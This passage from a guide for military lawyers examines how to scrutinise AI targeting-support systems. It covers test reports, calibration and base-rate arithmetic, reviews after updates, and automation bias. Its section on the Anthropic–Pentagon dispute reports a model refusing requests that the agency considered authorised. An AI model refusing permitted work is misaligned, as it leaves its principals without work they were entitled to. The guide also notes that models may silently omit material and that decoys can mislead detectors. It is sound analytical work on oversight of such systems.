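More testing helps, but it can't cover every condition on a battlefield. Assaad and Dorsey consider it almost impossible to assemble data that captures them all, because the terrain, the population and the civilians passing through vary. They don't think simulation can fully fill the gaps. Buchan argues that when nobody can explain why a system distinguishes combatants from civilians so well in tests, its success may be "more luck than judgement". That seems too harsh if the tests closely resembled the conditions in which the unit will use the system, because a long record of success in such tests is good evidence even without an explanation. But once conditions change, nobody can say whether the features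 the model relied on are still present.

An enemy will try to change those conditions. Camouflage and decoys can fool people too, but a change in appearance that a person would see through may still mislead a model. Buchan gives the example of someone altering a school bus so that a system takes it for a military transport vehicle. Intruders could also tamper with the software, during development or after a unit has started using it. The lawyer should ask whether the testers tried decoys, and whether an analyst looks at the original image before a detection goes into a target file. A different kind of sensor is a better check than a second picture, because the picture would show the same disguise.

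### Measuring something other than the legal question

An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying it would offer a definite military advantage at the time. No sensor measures either condition, so developers have to choose something that software can count, such as lorries arriving at night or telephone calls to known fighters, and treat it as a sign that the conditions are met.

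Sometimes the sign is good enough to justify a closer look, but the staff go wrong when they treat it as the answer. Gallitelli recalls that American forces in Vietnam counted enemy dead to measure progress in a war in which captured territory meant little. Units exaggerated the figures to please their superiors, and the count was a poor measure of the Viet Cong's determination to go on fighting. He cites a study by General Douglas Kinnard in which only 2 per cent of American commanders thought the body count was an effective measure. The same thing could happen to a targeting score if commanders judge their intelligence staff by how many high-scoring targets they produce.

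*The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, a chapter from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, argues that AI is making some of the law's relatively indeterminate terms more mechanical and objective in practice. This has some merit because a written measure is easier to inspect than one officer's instinct, and two headquarters can apply it in the same way. But a consistent measure can still fail to address the legal question.

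A simple way to test a system's score is to ask what civilian activity would produce the same result. A flour mill can also receive lorries at night, as an arms depot does. A fighter's doctor, landlord or brother may telephone every week. If the operator can't explain how the software distinguishes such activity from military activity, the score should carry little weight in deciding whether the target is lawful.

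### What a language model adds and leaves out

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting which words are likely to come next, given the documents and instructions it has received. The likely words are usually accurate, which is why its summaries are useful. But when the surrounding reports are all about rockets, the model can summarize an intercept that mentions "the delivery" as one that mentions "the rocket delivery". The invented word fits the context so well that a reader has no reason to question it.

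Omissions are harder to catch because nothing in the summary is wrong. A four-page report might say that a source thinks he saw launch tubes, that he was 800 metres away, and that a neighbour told him the site was a bakery supplier. A one-line summary that says "source reports launch tubes" leaves out the source's uncertainty, his distance and the neighbour's account, all of which a lawyer would want to know.

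Somebody therefore has to make two checks. An analyst can confirm that the two or three facts on which the strike depends appear in the original. Then the analyst, or the lawyer if there is time, reads the original for anything that counts against the strike. Links from each sentence to its source make the first check quicker but don't help with the second, because a missing caveat has no sentence to link from.

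### Changed behaviour after an update

Klaudia Klonowska, who researched these systems for her doctorate at the Asser Institute and the Amsterdam Law School, told the University of Amsterdam (2026) that engineers work alongside commanders and constantly update the interface, the data and the models. She said militaries usually can't test the updated systems adequately, and a small change to the code can have big consequences. Her thesis, *Techno-legal tinkering in war* (2026), argues that promises of gradual improvement can hide a system's inherent shortcomings.

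An update that fixes one mistake may cause another, because the same internal values in a model affect many of its outputs. Engineers might retrain a detector to stop it confusing flour lorries with rocket carriers and find that it now misses real rocket carriers in the rain. Performance can also change without a vendor update. A technician may lower the score at which the software raises an alert, or a new drone may supply sharper images than the model has processed before. Buchan also mentions systems that keep learning while in use, for which even thorough testing beforehand has limits.

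A unit can keep a small set of past cases with known answers and run them through the software again after every change. Twenty cases are far too few to measure an error rate, but if the answers to six of them change, the unit should stop and find out why. The set should include some awkward cases, such as the flour mill.

### What no output can settle by itself

A collateral damage estimate might indicate that an attack would probably kill four civilians. Whether four deaths would be excessive depends on what the attack is expected to achieve, and the two have no common unit of measurement. Buchan treats proportionality as a judgment that depends on context and that commanders usually make. *Artificial intelligence in military decision-making* (Zhou and Greipl, 2024) likewise discusses these systems in terms of preserving human judgement in legal determinations on the use of force. Software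 can improve the estimate, but the commander still has to weigh the expected deaths against the expected military advantage.

Software can't report information that nobody collected. If a drone never flew behind a warehouse, the file won't show any children who play there. A well-designed system might show the gap, but only if its developers specified what full coverage means. The lawyer can ask for a list of the times and angles covered, which is often more revealing than the images.

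A database entry may be out of date. It can show that an analyst saw rockets in a building on a certain date, but the owner may have moved them out the next morning. Copying the entry into a newer system can give it a newer date even though no one has checked the building again, so the lawyer should ask for the date of the last observation rather than the date of the file.

### Documents to request

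Trabucco and Larsen recommend that Danish commanders receive enough information about a system's training, testing and risks to meet the legal standard for their decisions. For a lawyer in any country, that means asking for at least the following, preferably before the unit starts using the system.

- Test reports for each function, with the number of cases, the kinds of mistake, and the name of whoever ran the test. A vendor's demonstration is not a test report.
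- The conditions tested: terrain, season, weather, sensor, altitude, and whether there were civilians and decoys.
- Data dates, for the training data and for the databases that the system searches. These are separate dates, and a new model can be searching a very old database.
- The version history, with what changed, when, and which tests the testers repeated afterwards.
- Known faults, including complaints from other units and near misses.
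- Any conditions that legal reviewers attached to the system's use.

Assaad and Dorsey suggest using system cards to record considerations specific to an AI system when its developers first plan it. A good card could meet half of these requests in two pages. It would need a date and a version number to show which version of the system it describes, because the system would soon change.

People will refuse some of these requests, and the right response depends on why. If a report is classified, the lawyer can ask for someone with clearance to read it and answer specific questions in writing. If the vendor cites trade secrets, the lawyer can point out that a list of test conditions reveals no source code, and the unit can run its own tests. If a coalition partner won't share its test report, it may still be willing to describe the restrictions it puts on its own forces. If the document doesn't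 exist, that is more worrying than any of these refusals.

A refusal to provide the software's test report doesn't make a strike unlawful. If a trusted observer is watching soldiers load rockets at a warehouse, the missing report hardly matters. Where the software supplies most of the evidence, the lawyer should advise the commander to treat its output as a tip and confirm it through a source that doesn't depend on the same system. If no such source is available, the lawyer should advise that the current file does not verify the target.

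The commander can also narrow the system's use, for example by letting the detector direct a drone but not nominate a building. Buchan proposes a similar approach for formal reviews, in which the technical experts have to satisfy the reviewers that a system is explainable, predictable and secure. If they can't, the reviewers may have to limit it to stable environments, require direct human control or even reject it. The lawyer should write down what was missing, who refused to provide it and what the commander decided.

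### Whether an AI-DSS needs an Article 36 review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. An AI-DSS is not a weapon in the ordinary sense, so the argument over whether Article 36 covers it is mostly about whether it counts as a "means" of warfare.

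Buchan adopts a definition of a means of warfare as equipment that directly affects a force's offensive capability but isn't itself a weapon. In his view, this includes software that helps people identify targets, even though a person makes the final decision, but not software that only maps terrain or helps a ship navigate.

Trabucco and Larsen point out that there is no international consensus on which systems need review. They discuss four criteria that Klonowska proposed: whether the system could make it harder for the state to comply with the law, whether it is integral to military decisions, whether it provides intelligence that people can act on, and whether its users intend it to affect the battlefield, directly or indirectly. A program that ranks targets seems to meet all four, but one that displays last night's radar emissions may not, because it only presents information.

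Trabucco and Larsen object that military procurement is already rigorous and could address many of Klonowska's concerns, perhaps through a legal review designed for AI that isn't part of a weapon. They concede that without a formal weapons review, a system may get less scrutiny for compliance with the law of armed conflict. Their objection also depends on the quality of procurement testing. Assaad and Dorsey say that the military and its suppliers have frequently sidelined testing to move faster, and Klonowska's remarks about updates support this. A specially designed review would be a sensible solution, but it would have to be set up first.

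The United States is not a party to the Protocol. It reviews weapons as a matter of policy and has said expressly that it does not regard Article 36 as customary law. Assaad and Dorsey think that the article arguably does reflect custom. Buchan is more doubtful, partly because of a 2019 report that fewer than 20 countries were known to conduct such reviews. Baker and colleagues describe the American policy as covering new means and methods of warfare, but Buchan, citing the Law of War Manual, says it covers only weapons and weapon systems. On his account, targeting software would need a review if it were an integral part of a missile system, but a separate AI-DSS at headquarters might never get one. A judge advocate therefore shouldn't assume that a review took place, and should ask to see it.

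States that must conduct a review can't leave it to the seller or to an ally. Britain reviews equipment for itself even when another country's forces already use it. A separate review matters especially for software, because the buyer may connect it to databases and weapons the seller never considered.

Even a thorough review has limited value on the night of a strike, because reviewers consider a system's normal or expected use and can't foresee every target. Assaad and Dorsey think that Lavender and Gospel could in principle have passed a formal review, and that the main difficulty was how the Israeli military used them, including the speed and volume of the targets they produced. For a strike cell, the most useful part of a review is often its list of conditions on the system's use. Buchan imagines an armed robotic vehicle that distinguishes civilians well at low speed on firm ground in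 good weather and badly otherwise, and suggests that the reviewer give commanders a checklist. A checklist for an AI-DSS might forbid using the system on buildings in towns, or with images more than six hours old. Reviews are often classified, but a lawyer who can't see the whole document can still ask for the conditions.

### Whether an update reopens the review

Buchan argues that a material change to an existing system makes it "new" again. A state must repeat its review if engineers modify network-defence software so that it can attack the enemy's network, but not if they make a drone lighter to save fuel. He rejects the view that AI needs continuous review, although Australia plans to review autonomous weapons throughout their life. A British policy document from 2016 sets a lower threshold, under which any change in a system's use or capability leads to further review.

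Assaad and Dorsey think systems that change after deployment may need continuous or repeated review. They cite Maven, which began as a tool for analysing video and became a targeting system after operators experimented with it. A review of the video tool wouldn't cover the targeting system. Buchan's test would also call for a new review, since a new function is clearly a material change.

The disagreement matters most when an update changes the system's performance but not its function. A retrained detector still detects vehicles, but it may now mistake civilian lorries for military ones twice as often. The better view is that such a change is material, because the review is meant to establish whether forces can use the system lawfully, and a change in its mistakes directly affects the answer. A new font on the screen would not be material. For the many updates between these two, someone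 has to compare the old and new versions before a lawyer can say whether the change is material.

### When the supplier changes

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows that a large change can happen for reasons that have little to do with how well a model works. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) recounts that on 27 February and 3 March the president and the defence secretary designated the company a supply-chain risk, ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and barred defence contractors from doing business with it. The court called the record behind those actions "slim".

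In August the California court held that the Pentagon had acted unlawfully under one statute. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, ruling two to one under a different statute, upheld the exclusion of Anthropic's products and held that the government did not have to show bad motive by the company. In October Anthropic asked the appeals court to reconsider (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

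The evidence in the case matters more to a lawyer in a strike cell than who wins it. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would breach its terms of use. The Pentagon feared that people could die if the model refused requests during an operation. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority noted Anthropic's admission that it builds restrictions into Claude, and thought it reasonable to fear that the company might alter the model to block work the Pentagon considered authorised.

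These answer the procedure's third question, about what a system will not do, and a unit needs such answers for every vendor's model. An operator who sees a refusal can turn to another tool, but gets no warning when a model answers and leaves out part of the material. Replacing a model can also remove an unwritten safeguard, if staff had come to treat refusals as a sign that a request needed a lawyer and the new model complies with the same requests.

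Breaking the system into functions shows what needs testing again. Test results for Maven's data fusion and damage assessment, which predate its language model, may still hold if nobody has changed those components. Results for summarising and drafting with Claude are almost no guide to how its replacement performs. Since Claude reportedly also helped the other components work together, testers should check whether information still passes between them intact.

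The change may also affect software that a unit doesn't associate with Anthropic, such as another vendor's planning tool that contained Claude. The Pentagon has told some contractors to remove the company's products from certain systems and deliverables, and Steptoe expects it to insist on this. The lawyer should ask each vendor whether its product contains a language model, which one, and whether it has changed since February.

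None of this clearly reopens a legal review in the United States, where a separate AI-DSS may never have had one. Britain would have to ask whether a similar replacement had changed the system's use or capability. Under Buchan's test, a new model that only summarises requests for spare parts is unlikely to be a material change. One that writes parts of target files could be, if it drops caveats that the old model kept or suggests targets where the old model only described them. To find out, the unit can run both models on the same past reports, or use the old model's saved summaries if that model is no longer available. Until someone has made this comparison, an analyst should check whatever the new model contributes to a target file against the original reports.

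## Explaining error rates and confidence scores

Test reports usually give percentages, such as the share of military buildings that a detector found. A commander looking at a flagged warehouse instead needs to know what share of the flagged buildings in the area are military. A lawyer can calculate this from the test percentages with simple arithmetic, as long as somebody can estimate how common military buildings are in the area. The numbers in the worked examples below are illustrative and don't describe any real system.

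### From test results to flagged buildings

Suppose an AI-DSS examines 10,000 buildings in and around a town, and 200 of them are military. The base rate, which is the share of examined items that are what the software is looking for, is 2 per cent. According to the test report, the software flags 90 per cent of military buildings and 5 per cent of civilian ones. Each flagged civilian building is a false positive.

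1. Military buildings flagged: 90% of 200 = 180. The software misses the other 20.
2. Civilian buildings in the area: 10,000 − 200 = 9,800.
3. False positives: 5% of 9,800 = 490.
4. All flagged buildings: 180 + 490 = 670.
5. Share of flagged buildings that are military: 180 ÷ 670 = 27%.

The software flags almost all of the town's military buildings and only one in twenty of its civilian ones. Nearly three in four flagged buildings are still civilian, because the town has 49 civilian buildings for every military one.

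Suppose the unit moves the software to a garrison district where 2,000 of the 10,000 buildings are military. It flags 1,800 of those and 400 of the 8,000 civilian buildings. The share of flagged buildings that are military rises to 1,800 ÷ 2,200, or 82 per cent, though nobody has changed the software.

A vendor could truthfully call this software "95 per cent accurate" in both places. In the town, it correctly flags 180 military buildings and correctly ignores 9,310 civilian ones, so it is right about 94.9 per cent of the 10,000 buildings. Almost all of those correct results are civilian buildings it ignored. A program that never flagged anything would score 98 per cent, because 98 per cent of the buildings are civilian. In the garrison district, overall accuracy is slightly lower, at 94 per cent, even though a flag there is three times as likely to be right.

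The vendor may also have tested the software on equal numbers of military and civilian buildings. With 1,000 of each, it would flag 900 military buildings and 50 civilian ones, so 95 per cent of its flags would be correct. That figure is true of the test, but in the town it is still 27 per cent. The lawyer should therefore ask what the 95 per cent is a percentage of, and request four counts: military buildings flagged, military buildings missed, civilian buildings flagged and civilian buildings not flagged.

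Usually nobody knows the base rate exactly, so it is sensible to try several values. If 1 per cent of the town's buildings are military, 15 per cent of the flags are right. If 5 per cent are military, 49 per cent of the flags are right. Analysts can also avoid estimating the base rate by picking 100 recent flags at random and investigating each one thoroughly. If 30 prove to be military, the true share of correct flags is probably between 20 and 40 per cent. This check does not measure missed targets, which analysts can find only by sampling the buildings that the software did not flag.

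Base rates explain part of the case for using weaker detectors at sea. In the podcast *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson says people have argued to her that once commercial ships have had time to leave a section of ocean, forces can treat what remains as hostile. On this argument, a detector that only shows that something is there may be good enough. If 90 of 100 remaining vessels are hostile, the illustrative software would flag 81 of them and an average of 0.5 civilian boats, so 99 per cent of its flags would be right. But the argument assumes that the civilians have left. If 90 of the 100 are fishing boats whose crews missed the warning, only 67 per cent of its flags would be right.

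Technicians can also make the software flag fewer buildings. Suppose a stricter setting finds only 70 per cent of military buildings but wrongly flags just 1 per cent of civilian ones. In the town, the software would then flag 140 military buildings and 98 civilian ones, so 59 per cent of the flags would be right. However, it would miss 60 military buildings instead of 20.

### What human review changes

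Analysts are supposed to check what the software flags. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that people remain responsible for validating the labels that Maven's AI models produce. How much checking helps depends on how many wrong flags and how many correct ones the analysts remove. The table starts from the 670 buildings flagged in the town and rounds to whole buildings.

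| Illustrative figures | No review | Careful review | Hurried review |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positives removed | none | 80% | 20% |
| Military buildings wrongly rejected | none | 10% | 2% |
| Military buildings left on the list | 180 | 180 − 18 = 162 | 180 − 4 = 176 |
| Civilian buildings left on the list | 490 | 490 − 392 = 98 | 490 − 98 = 392 |
| Total left on the list | 670 | 260 | 568 |
| Share that is military | 27% | 62% | 31% |

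In both kinds of review, an officer could honestly tell the commander that a person had checked every target. After the hurried review, though, the list still contains 392 civilian buildings, four times as many as after the careful one. But the careful review loses 18 real military buildings, and checking all 670 buildings at ten minutes each would take about 112 hours, compared with 11 hours at one minute each. Real reviewers' rates depend on their workload and how much they trust the software, so a lawyer should ask how many flags the reviewers rejected last week. If they rejected almost none, their work probably resembles the last column.

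A second careful review could further raise the share of the list that is right. If another team had the same error rates and its mistakes were unrelated to the first team's, about 146 military and 20 civilian buildings would remain, and 88 per cent of the list would be right. If both teams look at the same images and are misled by the same tarpaulins, the share may stay close to 62 per cent.

### A confidence score of 0.94

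The recommendation in The Cove's article came with a confidence score of 0.94, a number that the software attaches to its output. This score means a 94 per cent chance of being right only if the software is calibrated, which means that about 94 per cent of outputs scored 0.94 are correct, and likewise for other scores.

Testers can check whether a score of 0.94 means a 94 per cent chance of being right by collecting past outputs that scored about 0.94 and counting how many matched what was really there. If 470 of 500 were right, the score is accurate. If only 300 were right, a score of 0.94 means a 60 per cent chance, and the lawyer should give the commander that figure.

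The US Air Force found a much larger gap in an experimental target-recognition program, which Defense One reported in 2021 in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The program did well with data from a sensor that viewed a single missile from an oblique angle. It then received data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above. Major General Daniel Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", with a confidence of 90 per cent. He blamed the training data. The figures are rough because they come from his spoken account of one test, but the gap is too wide for rounding to explain.

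A different base rate can also spoil calibration, even if the sensor stays the same. Suppose testers calibrated the software in the garrison district, where 2,000 of 10,000 buildings are military. Of the 1,000 buildings that scored 0.94, 940 were military and 60 were civilian. The unit then takes the software to the town, where 200 buildings are military and 9,800 are civilian, and the software scores each kind of building exactly as before.

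- There are a tenth as many military buildings, so about 94 of them now score 0.94.
- There are 9,800 civilian buildings instead of 8,000, so the 60 becomes 60 × 9,800 ÷ 8,000, or about 74.
- The share that is military is 94 ÷ (94 + 74) = 56%.

The screen still shows a confidence score of 0.94, but the system's chance of being right is now only slightly above 50%. Engineers can correct the scores for a new base rate if they have a good estimate of it. The lawyer needs to know whether they have done so for this town and this version of the software.

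A system can be well calibrated overall and still perform poorly on one kind of target. For example, a system might give 1,000 recommendations a score of 0.94 each, 800 of them for rural targets and 200 for urban ones. If 98 per cent of the rural recommendations and 78 per cent of the urban ones are right, then 940 are right in total (784 + 156), and the system appears perfectly calibrated. But a recommendation about a warehouse in a town would have a 78 per cent chance of being right, not 94 per cent.

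Even if the calibration were perfect for every kind of target, about 60 in every 1,000 recommendations with a score of 0.94 would be wrong. A commander who approves a single strike may never see an error. A headquarters that acts on ten such recommendations has a 46 per cent chance of at least one error, if the errors are unrelated (1 − 0.94¹⁰ = 0.46). In practice, errors may cluster, with none for a week and then dozens in a night when the flour lorries are out.

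This matters more when there are many recommendations. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that Army leaders hope Maven will let firing units make 1,000 high-quality decisions in an hour, each choosing or dismissing a target. GZERO Media (2026) reports Manson's figures that Maven could process around 1,000 targets a day before it included language models and 5,000 afterwards. Nobody has published Maven's calibration, and processing a target is not the same as striking it. But if 5,000 recommendations a day all carried a perfectly calibrated score of 0.94, about 300 would be wrong.

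The commander should also know what the score measures. The screen might show only 0.94, the chance that the vehicles outside the warehouse are covered lorries. If 70 per cent of buildings with such lorries outside are rocket stores, then without other evidence the chance that this one is a rocket store is about 66 per cent (0.94 × 0.70). The possibility that the software is wrong about the lorries but the building is a rocket store anyway adds at most 6 percentage points.

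### Two sources or one

Commanders often ask for a second source before they approve a strike. Suppose each of two sources is wrong about 10 per cent of buildings. If their errors are independent, a mistake by one doesn't change the chance of a mistake by the other. Among 1,000 buildings, one source is wrong about 100, and the other is also wrong about 10 of those, so both are wrong about 1 per cent of buildings (0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01). But if one source copied its entries from the other's database, it adds no evidence, because it repeats all 100 mistakes and both are still wrong about 10 per cent of buildings.

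When two independent sources both call a building military, the probability that they are right depends on the base rate as well as on the 1 per cent chance that both are wrong. In the town, both sources would correctly identify 162 of the 200 military buildings (81 per cent) and would both mistake 98 of the 9,800 civilian buildings for military ones (1 per cent). So 62 per cent of the buildings that both call military would be military, not 99 per cent. If one source had copied the other, both would label 180 military and 980 civilian buildings as military, and the share would be 16 per cent.

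Two sources can make the same error even if neither copied the other. Two analysts may watch the same video, or a decoy may fool both a drone and a satellite. In such cases the joint error rate is between 1 and 10 per cent, and usually nobody can say where in that range. The lawyer can trace each report back to the original observation by asking who saw what, when, and with which sensor, and count reports of the same observation as one source.

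In Hendrix (2026), *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, Manson argues that the public can't judge whether faster decisions are adequately vetted unless the military discloses how many information sources it uses to corroborate each target. That number would be useful, but it can mislead if the sources repeat one another. CSIS reports that Central Command's version of Maven drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and some of those could easily overlap. One source from outside the military's systems may be more useful than several more from inside. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes a proposal to check targets automatically against public services such as Google Maps and send any anomalies to a person. A public map can also be out of date, but it is less likely than another military source to be out of date about the same building for the same reason.

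### Published figures for military image recognition

The public accuracy figures for military image recognition are mostly old, and the earliest are poor. Project Maven sent its first algorithms to Somalia, where more than half of their detections were wrong, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book on the project. During a live raid, though, an algorithm detected someone hiding in the bushes whom the human screeners had all missed. A detector that is usually wrong can still be useful if people treat its detections as leads to check.

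Manson told The Wire China that the algorithms eventually worked well enough in the desert, but their accuracy fell to 30 per cent or lower in the Philippines, where the background was green and the objects were different. In Ukraine they couldn't recognise objects in snow or tell which tanks had lost their turrets. Detection scores there dropped to between 10 and 30 per cent, then began to recover after vendors retrained the algorithms on new satellite images. Retraining took time, which a force may not have in the first days of a war.

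*Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites Pentagon data that Bloomberg reported in 2024. In those data, Maven correctly identified objects about 60 per cent of the time, against 84 per cent for human analysts, and its rate fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility.

Besides being old, these figures are ambiguous. Livingstone doesn't make clear what the 60 per cent is a share of. If it is the share of real objects that Maven found, Maven missed 40 per cent of them, and the figure doesn't show how many of its detections were false. If it is the share of detections that were right, the other 40 per cent were false. The comparison with analysts is uncertain too. Manson told The Wire China that the Maven team struggled to test its algorithms, partly because it lacked a human baseline. Testers may have had one by 2024, but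 a lawyer would want to know whether the people and the software saw the same images. For much of the imagery, the realistic alternative to the software is that nobody looks at it. In 2022 the technology chief of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day of the company's images.

No newer accuracy figure for Maven appears to be public. Officials have been more willing to publish figures on speed. The director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which took over Maven's image-recognition work in 2023, said that one targeting cell had cut its timeline from hours to minutes in an exercise, according to Breaking Defense (2025). The Cipher Brief's *Leveraging AI in No Fail Mission for U.S. Intelligence* reports an 80 per cent improvement in a year in latency, the delay before the software returns a detection. NGA's own page, *GEOINT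 Artificial Intelligence*, refers to "high accuracy". CSIS writes that the performance of the Maven Smart System has improved dramatically by all accounts since 2024, and that it speeds up decisions without any loss of rigour. However, its evidence is about productivity, including an exercise in which about 20 people matched a targeting cell from the Iraq war that had more than 2,000.

Today's models may well be much better than those of 2024, so a lawyer would mislead the commander by quoting the 60 per cent figure as Maven's current performance. It would also be misleading to treat faster processing as a sign of greater accuracy. Better figures probably exist inside the government. NGA has set up an accreditation scheme for image-analysis models, with formal evaluation criteria and a standard model card, and had accredited two models by 2025, according to MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI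 System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says*. Defense Daily's *NGA Launches Accreditation Pilot for AI Models* quotes NGA's director describing accreditation as an evaluation of how a program develops and tests its models. An accredited model can therefore still perform badly in a town where it was never tested, but the lawyer can ask for the model card and the test results behind it.

### Why no percentage is enough in law

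Commanders may reasonably ask how high an accuracy figure has to be. The law of armed conflict doesn't set a percentage. It has its own rule for cases of doubt, and there are good reasons why an accuracy figure can't supply a threshold, even though a fixed one would be easy to apply under pressure and would let investigators check afterwards whether the staff had respected it.

An accuracy figure describes a group of past cases. The 27 per cent figure for the town applies to the warehouse only if the flag is all that anyone knows about it. A reliable observer's report that rockets went in this morning would greatly raise the chance that the flag is correct, and a photograph of flour sacks on the loading bay would lower it. An accuracy figure also depends on what the testers counted as correct, which may be only that the system applied the right label, such as "lorry".

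Whether an attack is lawful also depends on what the commander could feasibly have done to verify the target. If a warehouse has a 97 per cent chance of holding rockets and a drone is free to look again, the remaining 3 per cent is a reason to send the drone. If a launcher is already firing, there may be no time for another check, and the commander has to decide on the evidence available. The consequences of an error also depend on where the attack takes place. Manson told Hendrix that people had always said to her that a miss would hit civilians in a city but water at sea, and that American forces would probably accept more risk in a war at sea.

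A threshold can still be useful as a minimum. A commander might order staff not to bring forward recommendations that score below 0.90, so that they spend their time on stronger cases. This works only if the scores are calibrated. The Air Force program would have met that minimum while being wrong three times out of four.

### Four sentences for the commander

For the warehouse at the edge of the town, using the illustrative figures above, a lawyer could say:

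1. "Of every hundred buildings the software flags in this town, we expect about 27 to be military and 73 to be civilian, before anyone checks them."
2. "The 0.94 is the software's own score, and nobody has tested whether it means 94 per cent here."
3. "Both reports on this warehouse come from the same database entry, so we have one source."
4. "These figures can't tell us what is in this building tonight, and if we can get a drone over the loading bay in time, the law requires us to look."

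## Why people over-rely on recommendations, and what reduces it

Telling people that a system makes mistakes doesn't always stop them from over-relying on it. *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility* (Coco, 2023) describes experiments in which pilots trusted automatic engine-fire detectors too much, even though they knew the detectors could fail. A commander may likewise understand that 73 of every 100 flagged buildings are civilian and still approve the next one on the list. Experiments with civilians, cadets and soldiers only partly support the Political Declaration's assumption that understanding a system reduces automation bias.

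### Bias, complacency and reasonable trust

Overreliance means giving a recommendation more weight than its demonstrated reliability in the circumstances justifies. An analyst shows automation bias, for example, by approving a warehouse as a rocket store because the software marked it as one, despite having a photograph of flour sacks on its loading bay. It would also be automation bias if the photograph were one click away and the analyst never looked for it.

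Coco describes complacency as monitoring a machine less vigilantly because one assumes, without checking, that it is working. Suppose another analyst has to scan drone video for ambulances that the detector misses. After three weeks without a miss, she stops scanning. When the detector does miss an ambulance, no box appears on the screen and she doesn't notice it. Psychologists call this an error of omission, and they call acting on a wrong recommendation an error of commission.

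A weaponeer who accepts a program's figure for how far a bomb throws fragments isn't necessarily over-relying on it. If testers have checked the program against hundreds of explosions in similar conditions, trusting it is reasonable, and working out the figure by hand would probably add mistakes. Even a well-tested program may sometimes be wrong, so a single bad outcome doesn't prove over-reliance, and neither does a high rate of approving its recommendations. The lawyer has to ask what the person could have checked and how well the tool had performed in similar conditions.

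People can also go wrong because the software never showed them an alternative. War on the Rocks (2026) distinguishes this from automation bias, in which a commander sees several plausible targets and gives too much weight to the recommended one. It describes workflows that narrow the options before the commander knows there is a choice. If the system has filtered out a scout's report, even a very sceptical commander can't take it into account, so someone has to look at what the system left out.

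### Why reliable software weakens checking

According to Coco, people trust machines more when they have less to do themselves, when the machine has worked well for a long time, and when they are busy with other tasks. The effect of reliability is a problem for armed forces, because they want reliable software. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, quote a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied.

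Better software can still reduce the total number of errors. Suppose one system is wrong about 10 per cent of targets and its reviewers catch half of the mistakes, leaving 5 per cent. A better system is wrong about 2 per cent, and its reviewers, who are used to its being right, catch only a tenth of the mistakes, leaving 1.8 per cent. But if the unit moves to a town where the better system is wrong about 25 per cent of targets, and the reviewers still catch only a tenth of the mistakes, 22.5 per cent of their decisions will be wrong. Coco reports the same pattern in aviation research, where people with a machine's help did better than people without it when the machine worked, and worse when it made an error.

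### An experiment in nine countries

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; final journal version 2024), Horowitz and Kahn tested how reliance varies with knowledge of AI among 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia, China and Britain. Participants decided whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own country or to an enemy. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds with 7 or 10 seconds and only a partial view of the aircraft.

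In most rounds, participants gave an answer, received advice, and could then keep their answer or change it. The researchers presented the adviser as an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random.

Horowitz and Kahn scored each person's AI background using a short quiz and questions about familiarity and experience. They estimated that people with the lowest scores changed their answer after AI advice 20 per cent of the time. The rate rose to 25 per cent at middling scores and fell to 16 per cent at the highest. The peak was close to the average score, which is roughly what an ordinary member of the public knows. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of people who know a little about a subject to overrate their grasp of it.

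The result makes it plausible, but doesn't establish, that slight knowledge of AI increases overreliance. The curve counts changed answers, including those where people appropriately followed good advice to correct a mistake. The study didn't assign people to learn about AI, so those with middling knowledge may have differed from the rest in other ways. Few people were near the top of the knowledge scale, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions correctly.

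Among people who had done badly in practice and had little AI background, only about half of the changes they made on AI advice corrected mistakes. The share rose to nearly 70 per cent among those with the most AI background. People who got every practice picture right changed their answers after AI advice 18 per cent of the time, compared with over 25 per cent for those who got none right.

### Experiments with cadets and soldiers

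Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier experiment who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The comparison used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide. The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, and the civilians did so in 9 per cent.

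Those percentages look low partly because the trials include rounds in which the advice was right. For rounds with wrong advice, Kahn and colleagues estimated that the advice changed cadets' answers 8.3 per cent of the time and civilians' answers 18.2 per cent of the time, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and AI background. Wrong advice had this effect on cadets even though they could check the task for themselves.

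Being a cadet predicted fewer mistakes in the statistical model. The cadets also knew more about AI, but AI background didn't predict mistakes. Military training in general, the kind of person who goes to West Point, and the wish to do well in front of an instructor could all have contributed to the cadets' better results. Kahn and colleagues say they can't prove that training was the cause.

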